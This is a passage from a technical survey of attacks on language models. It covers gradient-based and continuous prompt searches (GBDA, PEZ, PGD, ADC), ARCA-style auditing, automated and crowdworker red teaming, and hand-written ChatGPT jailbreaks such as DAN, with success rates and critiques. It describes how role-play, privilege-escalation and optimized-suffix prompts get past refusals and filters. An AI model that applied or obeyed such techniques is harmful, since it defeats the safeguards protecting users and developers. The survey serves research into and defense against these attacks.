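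Two methods that later served as standard baselines for attacks on chatbots tried to solve the problem differently. One replaces the tokens with probabilities, and the other checks the loss at real tokens throughout the search.

### GBDA and the Gumbel-softmax

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built an attack from the outset, though against classifiers. Their method, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. A matrix $\Theta$ holds a score for every token at every position, and the softmax of row $i$ gives the probabilities $\pi_i$ of the tokens at position $i$. The aim is a matrix for which texts $z$ drawn from the distribution $P_\Theta$ fool the classifier on average:

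$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta}\big[\ell(z, y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ falls to zero once some wrong label beats the correct label $y$ by a chosen margin.

Drawing a token blocks the gradient because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the drawn token the same and occasionally switches it to a different one. The Gumbel-softmax gets around this in two stages. The first stage draws a random number $u_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token $j$, computes the noise $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, and adds it to the token's score. The token with the highest total is then a random draw with exactly the softmax probabilities. All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on $\Theta$.

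The remaining obstacle is the act of picking the highest total, which is still a jump. The second stage replaces it with another softmax, whose temperature $T$ controls how sharply it favours the highest total:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

Two tokens with scores 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the noise added to the scores is 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the first token is chosen. The formula gives the tokens weights of 0.57 and 0.43 at $T = 1$, and 0.95 and 0.05 at $T = 0.1$, which is close to choosing only the first token. At either value of $T$, the weights change smoothly with the scores, so a program can compute a gradient.

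The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, $\sum_j \tilde{\pi}_{ij}\, e_j$. For example, the vector $(0.85, 0.75)$ is the average with weights 0.4 on A, 0.35 on B and 0.25 on C. Rounding to the token with the most weight gives A, but rounding to the nearest token gives B. Neither method takes the loss into account.

GBDA samples real texts from its learned distribution instead of rounding its averages. After 100 gradient steps, Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts, stopping when one fooled the classifier. They needed several attempts because a low loss on the averages does not guarantee that every sampled text will work. Penalties for unlikely text and changes of meaning kept the results close to the original.

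The attack cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. Accuracy fell below 10% in almost every case across three models and several tasks. But some successes look doubtful. In one pair of sentences about limits on pesticides, the program replaced "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". The change arguably removes the contradiction, so the new answer may be more accurate.

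An attacker can also draw an almost endless supply of texts from the learned distribution to try on other models. Using texts drawn from a distribution optimized on GPT-2, the team reduced the BERT news classifier's accuracy to 8.8%. The attack took 107 queries and needed only the classifier's labels, not its confidence scores.

### PEZ

A search can also round to the nearest token after every gradient step, as Wallace and colleagues had tried for their triggers, but this often gets stuck. In the earlier example, the current token is at $(1, 0)$ with a gradient of $(0.5, -1)$, so a step of size 0.1 leads to $(0.95, 0.1)$. The current token is still the nearest one, so rounding undoes the step and the next step repeats it. Larger steps can reach a different token, but then the method depends heavily on the step size.

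PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps the moved vector and rounds only a copy of it. If $P$ is the continuous prompt and $\text{Proj}$ replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, one step is

$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} \mathcal{L}(P')$$

The method computes the gradient at real tokens but applies the update to the continuous vectors. In the example, the vector moves by $(-0.05, 0.1)$ at each step as long as the nearest token stays the same. After six steps it is at $(0.7, 0.6)$, where the nearest token is B, so the method computes the next gradient at B. Small updates in the same direction add up until the nearest token changes. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

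A PEZ step needs one forward and one backward pass, far fewer than AutoPrompt needs to test its shortlist. But PEZ doesn't check whether a new token is better before adopting it. In the example, the search happened to reach B, the better candidate, without comparing it with A.

Wen and colleagues mainly wanted prompts for image generators. Given a picture, PEZ searched for eight tokens whose representation in CLIP, a model that relates text to images, matched the picture's. The team then gave the tokens to Stable Diffusion and measured how similar the new image was to the original. On one of four image collections, the average similarity was 0.697, almost the same as the 0.707 scored by a popular tool that used about 77 tokens. An eight-vector soft prompt built with CLIP scored only 0.408, even though Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder.

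A test on film reviews shows how much accuracy is lost when prompts are restricted to tokens, and how well those prompts work on another model. Using GPT-2 Large, the team compared PEZ with a soft prompt and with two methods that round at every step. They then tried the token prompts on OPT-6.7B, a larger model from another developer. "Template only" means the fixed wording around the review with no optimized prompt.

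| Prompt | Accuracy on GPT-2 Large | Accuracy on OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Rounding at every step (two methods) | 87.6% and 88.3% | 65.3% and 61.7% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | cannot be moved |

On GPT-2 Large, the token prompts all scored about five points below the soft prompt, and PEZ had no clear advantage over the methods that round at every step. PEZ's prompts did better on the other model.

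The team also tried PEZ as an attack. The image service Midjourney had banned a word because of a copyright dispute over a famous photograph. PEZ found a prompt that matched the meaning of the original request without using the word, and Midjourney reproduced the photograph. When the team banned more words, the search found prompts that avoided those too. However, the attack only bypassed a word filter, not a model trained to refuse.

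### Continuous attacks on aligned models

GBDA and PEZ soon had a poor reputation as attacks on chatbots. Carlini and colleagues included GBDA in their tests of June 2023, and the July 2023 paper on the suffix attack used both methods as baselines. The suffix attack used an algorithm called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches directly over tokens. Two studies from 2024 show that searches over continuous vectors can sometimes produce text that breaks aligned models, contrary to what GCG's success had suggested.

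Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) write in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that earlier attempts of this kind had negligible success. They attribute part of GBDA's difficulty to the Gumbel-softmax. At a low temperature, each sample is close to a single token, but nothing pushes the underlying distribution to concentrate on one.

Their own attack stores the token weights for each position directly. After each gradient step, a projection finds the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. If a step leaves three tokens with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each and sets the negative result to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Tokens with little weight therefore drop out. A second projection limits how evenly the weights may spread. At every step the program also takes the heaviest token at each position, measures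 the true loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. In one run the attack narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

Given 60 seconds per request, this attack succeeded on 87% of requests to the chat model Vicuna, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The test used 100 requests, so the four-point gap between this attack and GCG could be due to chance. The team had also used 50 of those requests to tune the attack's settings. Success again meant only that the reply contained no refusal phrase. Even so, GBDA's 40% is hard to reconcile with Geisler and colleagues' statement that GBDA is "virtually unable to fool aligned LLMs".

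Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, measured the rounding problem more directly. When they optimized the weights freely and then rounded, the loss rose sharply, because each position was a blend of many tokens. Their method, ADC, therefore allows fewer tokens per position as the attack gets closer to its goal. The number allowed is

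$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly})$$

With ten wrong predictions, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With one wrong prediction it is 2.7, and with none it is 1, so each position is a real token and no rounding is needed. When $S$ is not a whole number, the program gives some positions one more token than others.

The team tested the idea by comparing this schedule with fixed limits. The table shows the success rate on 520 harmful requests, as judged by a trained classifier.

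| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama 2, a limit of one token gave the search too little freedom, and blends of three tokens stopped working once they were converted to text. GCG succeeded on 53.8% of the same requests with slightly more computation.

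ADC also depended on momentum, a standard technique that carries earlier gradients over into later steps. Without it, ADC's success rate on Llama 2 fell to 4%. Hu and colleagues avoid computing the weights through a softmax, which GBDA uses, because a token whose weight is near zero then gets almost no gradient and can hardly regain weight. GCG still did better at making Llama 2 produce an exact harmful sentence, succeeding 41.3% of the time compared with 32.6% for ADC.

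Later work kept the continuous approach but changed the update rule, the target or the way vectors are turned into text. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) multiplies the token weights by a factor that depends on the gradient, so they can't become negative. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) combines projected gradient descent with replies sampled from the model, so the target changes during the search. *LARGO* (2025) optimizes a soft prompt, has the model describe the vectors in words, converts the description back into vectors and repeats. This replaces rounding to the nearest tokens and yields suffixes that look like harmless prose.

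*Claudini* (2026) reports almost identical average scores for projected gradient descent (4.44), ADC (4.47) and GCG (4.43). GBDA and PEZ score about 11, and lower scores apparently mean stronger attacks. The poor reputation of continuous search is therefore fair for GBDA and PEZ, but not for continuous methods in general.

All of these searches still need a model's weights, but those that produce text can be run on an open model and the results used on a closed one, which is impossible with soft prompts. Hu and colleagues optimized suffixes on two versions of Vicuna and then tried them on OpenAI's closed models. The suffixes succeeded on 90% of a set of requests to GPT-3.5 and 52% to GPT-4, compared with 87% and 47% for GCG.

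## Searching for prompts and harmful outputs together: ARCA, March 2023

Most of the searches described so far look for an input that leads to an output or label someone has already chosen. A developer checking a model before release may not know which bad output to look for. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for the prompt and the output together, which they call auditing. Their algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), looks for any pair with a stated property, such as a harmless prompt that the model continues with an insult. They wanted a method that could find rare failures, including ones a human tester would not think to look for, and that needed only a new scoring rule for each new kind of failure.

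### The objective

Let $x$ be a prompt, $o$ an output, and $f(x)$ the text that the model writes after $x$ if it always picks the most likely next token, a procedure called greedy decoding. An audit score $\phi(x,o)$ measures how well the pair matches the behaviour under investigation. The problem is then

$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \phi(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

Without the constraint, the search could pair any harmless prompt with any insult, whether or not the model would ever write it. Jones and colleagues used three main kinds of score:

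| Behaviour | Audit score $\phi(x,o)$ |
|---|---|
| The model writes a particular text $o^*$ | 1 if $o = o^*$, otherwise 0 |
| A harmless prompt leads to a toxic output | High if each prompt token is probably harmless and each output token probably toxic |
| A French or German prompt leads to an English output | High if each token probably belongs to the right language |

Greedy decoding jumps from one token to another, so the constraint gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. Jones and colleagues replaced it with a reward for outputs that the model considers likely:

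$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the likelihood counts relative to the audit score. If $p(o \mid x)$ is above 0.5, $o$ must be the greedy output. The probability of $o$ is a product of one factor per token, and no factor exceeds 1, so each factor must also be above 0.5, which makes that token the most likely one at its position. Much lower values of $p(o \mid x)$ are often enough. Three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each give a product of only 0.064, but greedy decoding still selects all three if every alternative is below 0.4.

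A developer could also use $\phi$ as a filter on the finished product. Jones and colleagues object that a filter blocks harmless text when $\phi$ wrongly flags it, which can affect some groups more than others, and that a model controlling a moving car can't simply withhold an instruction. In an audit, a false alarm does little harm. An audit can also expose a whole class of failures even when $\phi$ recognizes only some of them.

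### One token at a time

Coordinate ascent improves one variable while holding the others fixed. In ARCA the variables are the tokens of both texts:

1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens.
2. Go to the next position, first through the prompt and then through the output.
3. Give every token in the vocabulary an approximate score for that position.
4. Put each of the 32 best tokens into the text, compute the true objective, and keep the token with the highest value.
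5. Stop if the model's greedy output is exactly $o$ and the audit score has passed a threshold. Otherwise continue, for up to 50 sweeps through all the positions.

If the auditor has fixed the output in advance, ARCA changes only the prompt. Like AutoPrompt, it makes a shortlist in step 4, but it computes the approximate scores in step 3 differently.

The gradient is misleading for output tokens. When the model predicts the last token of an output, that token isn't yet part of its input, so the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ with respect to the token's embedding is zero. For an earlier output token, the gradient reflects how well the token prepares for the ones after it but not how likely it was to appear in the first place. Jones and colleagues therefore split the objective for a token $v$ at output position $i$ into two parts:

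$$\underbrace{\phi + \lambda \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)}_{\text{approximated}} \; + \; \underbrace{\lambda \log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x)}_{\text{exact}}$$

Computing the second part exactly takes little compute, because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible token at position $i$. Suppose the output has two tokens and the search is choosing the first. Token A has a probability of 0.001 after the prompt and gives the second token a probability of 0.9. Token B has a probability of 0.3 and gives the second token 0.2. The whole output has a probability of 0.0009 with A and 0.06 with B. The first part alone would favour A, even if it were estimated perfectly, but adding the second part puts B well ahead.

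The first part still requires an estimate, and here ARCA changes HotFlip's formula. HotFlip takes the gradient at the current token, although a replacement may lie far away from it. ARCA draws $k$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$, takes the gradient at each of them, and averages. If $g(v)$ is the part to be estimated, the score is

$$\tilde{g}(v) = e_v^{\top} \, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_{e_{v_j}} g(v_j)$$

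leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The team used 32 random tokens, as many as their graphics processors could reliably hold, and computed all the gradients in one batch.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, using the gradient at the current token led to choosing candidate A at $(0,1)$, although B at $(1,1)$ was better. Suppose that ARCA draws two random tokens, where the gradients of the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) are $(-0.7, -0.8)$ and $(-0.1, -1.2)$. Their average is $(-0.4, -1.0)$, and its dot products with the embeddings are −1.0 for A, −1.4 for B and −0.8 for C, so B now has the lowest predicted loss. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary. They offer no proof, but their first experiment isolates the effect of averaging.

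### Finding prompts for a fixed output

That experiment used the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. From a collection of 1.8 million online comments, the team selected comments of one to three tokens that at least half of the human annotators had called toxic. This gave 68 target outputs of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA each searched five times for a prompt of two to eight tokens that made the model write exactly the target. The prompt could not contain any token from the output, or a close variant of one, which ruled out simple repetition.

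ARCA nearly always did best, but all three methods failed more than half the time on three-token outputs. Some outputs may have no prompt that produces them, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only outputs for which at least one run of any method had worked. By that measure, ARCA succeeded on 58% of three-token outputs on GPT-2, AutoPrompt on 29% and GBDA on 4%. These rates overstate the success of all three methods, because they also exclude outputs that had a working prompt no run found, but they are still useful for comparing ARCA with AutoPrompt. Jones and colleagues credit averaging for ARCA's improvement over AutoPrompt, since the exact term plays no part when the output is fixed.

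The second set of targets was the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Unrestricted searches often returned lists of capitalized words, so the team also ran a version that allowed only lowercase tokens in the prompt. The table gives the average success rate across prompt lengths.

| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
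| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. Jones and colleagues count some of the completions as factual errors. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had left that office. But a name after a two-word fragment isn't necessarily a claim, and the search had looked specifically for fragments that led to those names. A full question would be a better test of what the model gets wrong.

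### Searching for both texts

The exact term matters when the output is free to change. For the search for harmless prompts with toxic outputs, Jones and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability $p_{\text{tox}}$ that each token is toxic by itself, and added up the logarithms:

$$\phi(x,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i)$$

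The researchers first considered scoring whole texts with a neural classifier, but the search found texts that fooled the classifier without being toxic. A prompt-output pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01, at least one output token was above 0.5, and the output was the model's greedy continuation of the prompt. ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models at every length tested, while AutoPrompt never found one.

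The team then added a term that favoured fluent prompts. They also fixed the opening words, usually a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a". This produced many defamatory statements about public figures. However, scoring tokens one by one can't detect a prompt that is suggestive as a whole. Several of the published prompts themselves hint at a crime or at sex, so the outputs are less surprising than the scores imply.

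The same weakness is clearer in the language experiment. ARCA again found some pairs and AutoPrompt found none. But many of the "French" prompts consist of words such as "tenant", "latitude" and "chef", which are also English. In another case the prompt was "trop", French for "too much", and GPT-2 continued it as the beginning of "tropical". These pairs meet the formal criterion, but they hardly show a model abruptly changing language.

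### Transfer to davinci-002

Jones and colleagues also tested whether prompts found on GPT-2 worked on a much larger model that they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. They gave davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, 100 random three-token prompts that GPT-2 had continued with a two-token toxic comment. It produced the identical output for 4% of the prompts and the same first token for 50%. The team read the outputs and judged 21% toxic.

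The prompts in this test did not have to be harmless. Most of the ten randomly chosen prompts that the team printed from such searches contain insults or obscenities, and a model trained on web text could well continue abuse with more abuse. Jones and colleagues report no rate for ordinary abusive prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 21% comes from the search. The 4% is better evidence of how rarely an exact result carried over.

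The prompts found for GPT-J also read more naturally than those found for GPT-2, even though the search didn't reward fluency. The GPT-J prompts had a log-perplexity 1.8 points lower on average, as measured by davinci-002. Lower values mean more predictable text.

### Control of the last tokens

In all these experiments the model's output began immediately after the text that ARCA had optimized. Carlini and colleagues describe a more general case, in which the model receives

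$$P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}}$$

where the attacker writes $X$, and the text before and after it is fixed. ARCA assumes that $P_{\text{post}}$ is empty. This assumption is reasonable for code completion, where a program sends the model a file up to the cursor and the model continues from there. Whoever wrote the last line controls the tokens just before the output.

In a chatbot, $P_{\text{post}}$ contains at least the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Many of ARCA's prompts work by leaving a phrase, or even a word, unfinished. After "trop" alone, the most likely continuation may be the rest of "tropical". When the marker follows "trop", the model starts a new message as the assistant instead of completing the word. An attacker can include the marker in the search, but the optimized tokens must then influence the reply despite the fixed text in between. When Carlini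 and colleagues ran ARCA under these conditions in June 2023, it succeeded in at most 8% of attempts on the aligned chatbot Vicuna.

An auditor who makes this assumption is choosing what to test. A developer can learn something about the model by putting any text before the output, but users of the finished chatbot may not be able to trigger a failure found that way. Jones and colleagues also say it is an unsolved problem to certify that a model lacks a given failure.

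### Language models as auditors

ARCA requires the model's gradients. *CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement and kept two of ARCA's goals, eliciting senators' names and eliciting toxic statements about public figures. It used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 as an auditor. The auditor writes a prompt, the target model continues it, and the auditor receives a reward if the continuation has the stated property, plus a bonus for using unfamiliar tokens. On the toxicity task, the auditor scored above 80% against Llama 3 8B after about 15,000 queries. The name task was easier than ARCA's because the auditor's instructions already contained the senators' names. Some of the auditor's successful prompts repeat the name, which Jones and colleagues had forbidden in ARCA.

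ARCA also starts again from random tokens for each new target and tends to return gibberish. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained an "investigator" model $p_\theta$ to write a prompt $x$ for any requested output $y$. Jacob Steinhardt is an author of both papers, and the new objective keeps ARCA's log-probability as its main term:

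$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,x}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the target model. The second term rewards variety among the prompts, and the third penalizes prompts to which the target model assigns low probability. Li and colleagues trained the investigator first on ordinary conversations with prompt and response swapped, and then on comparisons of which prompts worked better. Some runs converged on asking the target to repeat the desired sentence. Li and colleagues therefore penalized prompts favoured in earlier rounds, and later rounds found other strategies, such as opening with a summary that leads naturally to the output. On a subset of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 100% against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B.

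Failures that develop over a conversation don't fit into a single prompt and output. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, searched three-turn conversations, again working on both the input and the output. One language model plays the user and revises its strategy after seeing how earlier conversations scored. On the output side, the program combines two sets of next-token probabilities from the target model:

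$$\text{score}(v) = \log p_{\text{plain}}(v) + \beta \log p_{\text{steered}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{plain}}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the conversation and the reply so far, and $p_{\text{steered}}(v)$ is its probability when the model also receives an instruction to show the behaviour and an opening phrase for its reply. The weight $\beta$ controls the steering, and the program excludes tokens that are too unlikely without the instruction.

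Across four small open models and eight behaviours, the method scored higher than the unmodified auditing program in 30 of 32 combinations. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score from a judge model rose from 51% with the unmodified program to 100% with the method. Changing the inputs alone raised it to 66%, and steering the outputs alone raised it to 99.5%. These percentages measure how strongly the behaviour appears in the selected conversations, not how often users would encounter it. A steered reply is only something the model could plausibly write, whereas ARCA's pairs contain what a model writes every time under greedy decoding. Ordinary sampling eventually reached the same scores but took many more attempts.

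Developers also use language models to audit models before release. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one model simulates situations for the target and another scores the transcripts. In its first published test, 111 starting instructions elicited behaviours including deception and cooperation with misuse across 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

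## Red teaming and hand-written jailbreaks, 2022 and 2023

Anyone who can send a chatbot a message can try to make it misbehave, without access to its weights or gradients. Developers organize such attempts before release to find and fix problems, a practice known as red teaming. In 2022 one research team used a language model for red teaming, and another used several hundred crowdworkers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, users began attacking it on their own initiative and shared the prompts that worked.

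### A language model as the attacker

Gradient searches like that of Wallace and colleagues often return strings that no ordinary user would type. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted fluent questions, because these reveal failures that users might run into. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The chatbot had no refusal training, only a hand-written text at the start of its input describing how it should behave.

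Gopher also wrote the questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability $r$ that the answer was offensive. The team first had Gopher continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. This gave half a million different questions, and the classifier flagged the chatbot's answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

The team then used these results to write more effective questions. They put five of the earlier questions into Gopher's prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the offensiveness score of the answer it drew and $T = 0.1$. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose answer scored 0.1. Separately, they fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive answers. Both methods raised the share of offensive answers, but the fine-tuned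 model's questions were less varied.

Reinforcement learning had the largest effect. Training started from the fine-tuned model and gave each question a reward of $-\log(1-r)$, with a penalty for moving too far from that model's original behaviour. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive answer. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which led to offensive answers. The 40% therefore mostly reflects one weakness found thousands of times. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier study.

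The automatic method also found problems that those people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive answers, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset. The team traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times. They could also test for other harms by changing the first line of the list. Gopher generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the answers contained one. Some were real numbers that the chatbot gave as its own.

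Such a test misses any harm that its classifier fails to recognize. Perez and colleagues also point out that if no question causes a failure, this is evidence of low risk only for the kind of question tested. Most of their tests used a single conversational question, which is very different from the long role-play instructions that ChatGPT's users would soon write.

### Crowdworkers against four types of model

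For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot say harmful things. For each attack, a worker chose a topic and talked with the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The team collected 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers did not know which model they were talking to.

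| Model type | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation in front of the worker's messages |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless replies |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a preference model picked the two least harmful |
| RLHF | The prompted model, trained further to score well with the preference model |

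The team trained the preference model on the workers' choices between replies. Nearly half of all the attacks were on the largest prompted model, because the team needed this training data.

The paper's headline result, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew while the other types did not, holds for only one of the two measures. The preference model's scores for RLHF models improved with size, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend for any type. Because RLHF had trained the models to raise those scores, the improvement could partly reflect better optimization of the scores rather than greater resistance to human attacks.

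Rejection sampling did best on the workers' ratings, and at 52 billion parameters RLHF only matched it on the preference model's score. This is stronger evidence of a real effect, although Ganguli and colleagues note that the rejection sampling models tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Prompting with the fourteen sample conversations made little difference on either measure, though it had reduced toxicity on a fixed list of prompts in the team's earlier work. The team suggests that those prompts may have been less adversarial than a person who can change approach during a conversation.

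About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks in the dataset, and some saved time by filling in a template with one group or insult after another. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, though reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which ones had succeeded.

The workers also left some kinds of attack untried. None of them asked for malicious code, even though the training data included programs. The dataset also contains no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's staff had found in informal tests that the RLHF model would produce offensive text in response to such requests. Within a few months, role play had become the best-known way to attack ChatGPT.

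### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known persona was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The prompt told ChatGPT to answer the user's questions as a different AI system that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Business Insider traces the idea to an electrical engineering student who posted on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Neowin, citing CNBC, dates the first version to December 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how the persona gave its "thoughts" on Hitler, a subject on which ChatGPT would normally decline to give an opinion.

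Users kept revising the prompt. According to Vice, one posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, and version 6.0 followed three days later. Some versions included a make-believe points system that penalized the character for refusing. The user who posted DAN 5.0 soon wrote that OpenAI might have weakened it, but Futurism reported that the user had not confirmed this. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few failures are weak evidence of a patch.

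Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported in April that OpenAI learned from users' jailbreak attempts and could warn, suspend or ban the people who made them. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative told Business Insider that jailbreakers were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails.

### Testing the shared prompts

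By that spring a website called Jailbreak Chat was collecting these prompts. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 of them into three types. A prompt could belong to more than one type.

| Type | What the prompt does | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Places the request in a role play, an experiment or another imagined setting | 97% |
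| Privilege escalation | Claims a special mode or authority that lifts the restrictions | 18% |
| Attention shifting | Turns the request into another task, such as translating or continuing a text | 6% |

The team wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They combined every question with every prompt and sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, 31,200 queries in all. By their count, the models gave prohibited content 87.2% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 74.6% for GPT-4. (The text of the paper gives 87.2% for GPT-4, but its own tables contradict this.)

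Both figures include two categories, political campaigning and government decisions, in which the models answered every question even without a jailbreak, so the other six categories show the prompts' effect more clearly. In those six, GPT-4 answered 8 of 150 plain questions (5%) and 66% of questions that came with a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 83% with a jailbreak. GPT-4 was most resistant on harmful content such as harassment and violence, where the prompts worked 45% of the time.

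Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN, with 200 attempts each. Version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, version 7.0 196 times, version 8.6 197 times and version 9.0 all 200 times. Fifty of the 200 attempts were on the two unrestricted categories, so version 5.0 succeeded on only 43 of the 150 that required a jailbreak. The team attributes this to OpenAI having begun to block the older wording. However, they did not measure how well version 5.0 worked when it was new, and the later versions may have been better written.

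The comparison between kinds of prompt is also weak. Success rates for the ten narrower patterns within the three types ranged from 69.0%, for prompts that disguised the request as a program to run, to 93.5%, for prompts that simulated a jailbreak. But the counts imply that each of these two patterns contained only two prompts, so the difference may be due to the wording of individual prompts.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later gathered a much larger collection for *Do Anything Now*, with 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, most of which users had tagged as such. A program grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording, and eleven groups had at least nine members. The team chose five prompts from each of these groups and combined them with 390 questions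 on 13 prohibited subjects, asking each question five times. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
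| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because the 13 subjects again include some that the models hardly restricted, such as political lobbying and legal advice. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of plain questions, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one. Some of the jailbreaks averaged in the middle column made matters worse for the attacker. One cast GPT-3.5 as an erotic character, and the model declined a request for campaign emails because the character did not write such things. On PaLM 2, the average jailbreak barely helped.

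These experiments showed that a user's message alone could undo a model's refusals. The attackers had no access to the weights and could not change the chat template or the developer's instructions, yet the best prompts worked on nearly every question. The prompts also transferred between models without any optimization. Most had been written for ChatGPT, and the best of them still worked on models from four other developers and research groups.

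### How the prompts spread

Attackers did not need to know how to write a jailbreak, because they could use ones that others had posted. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, and 79% of the accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. One Discord user posted 36 prompts over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they came out.

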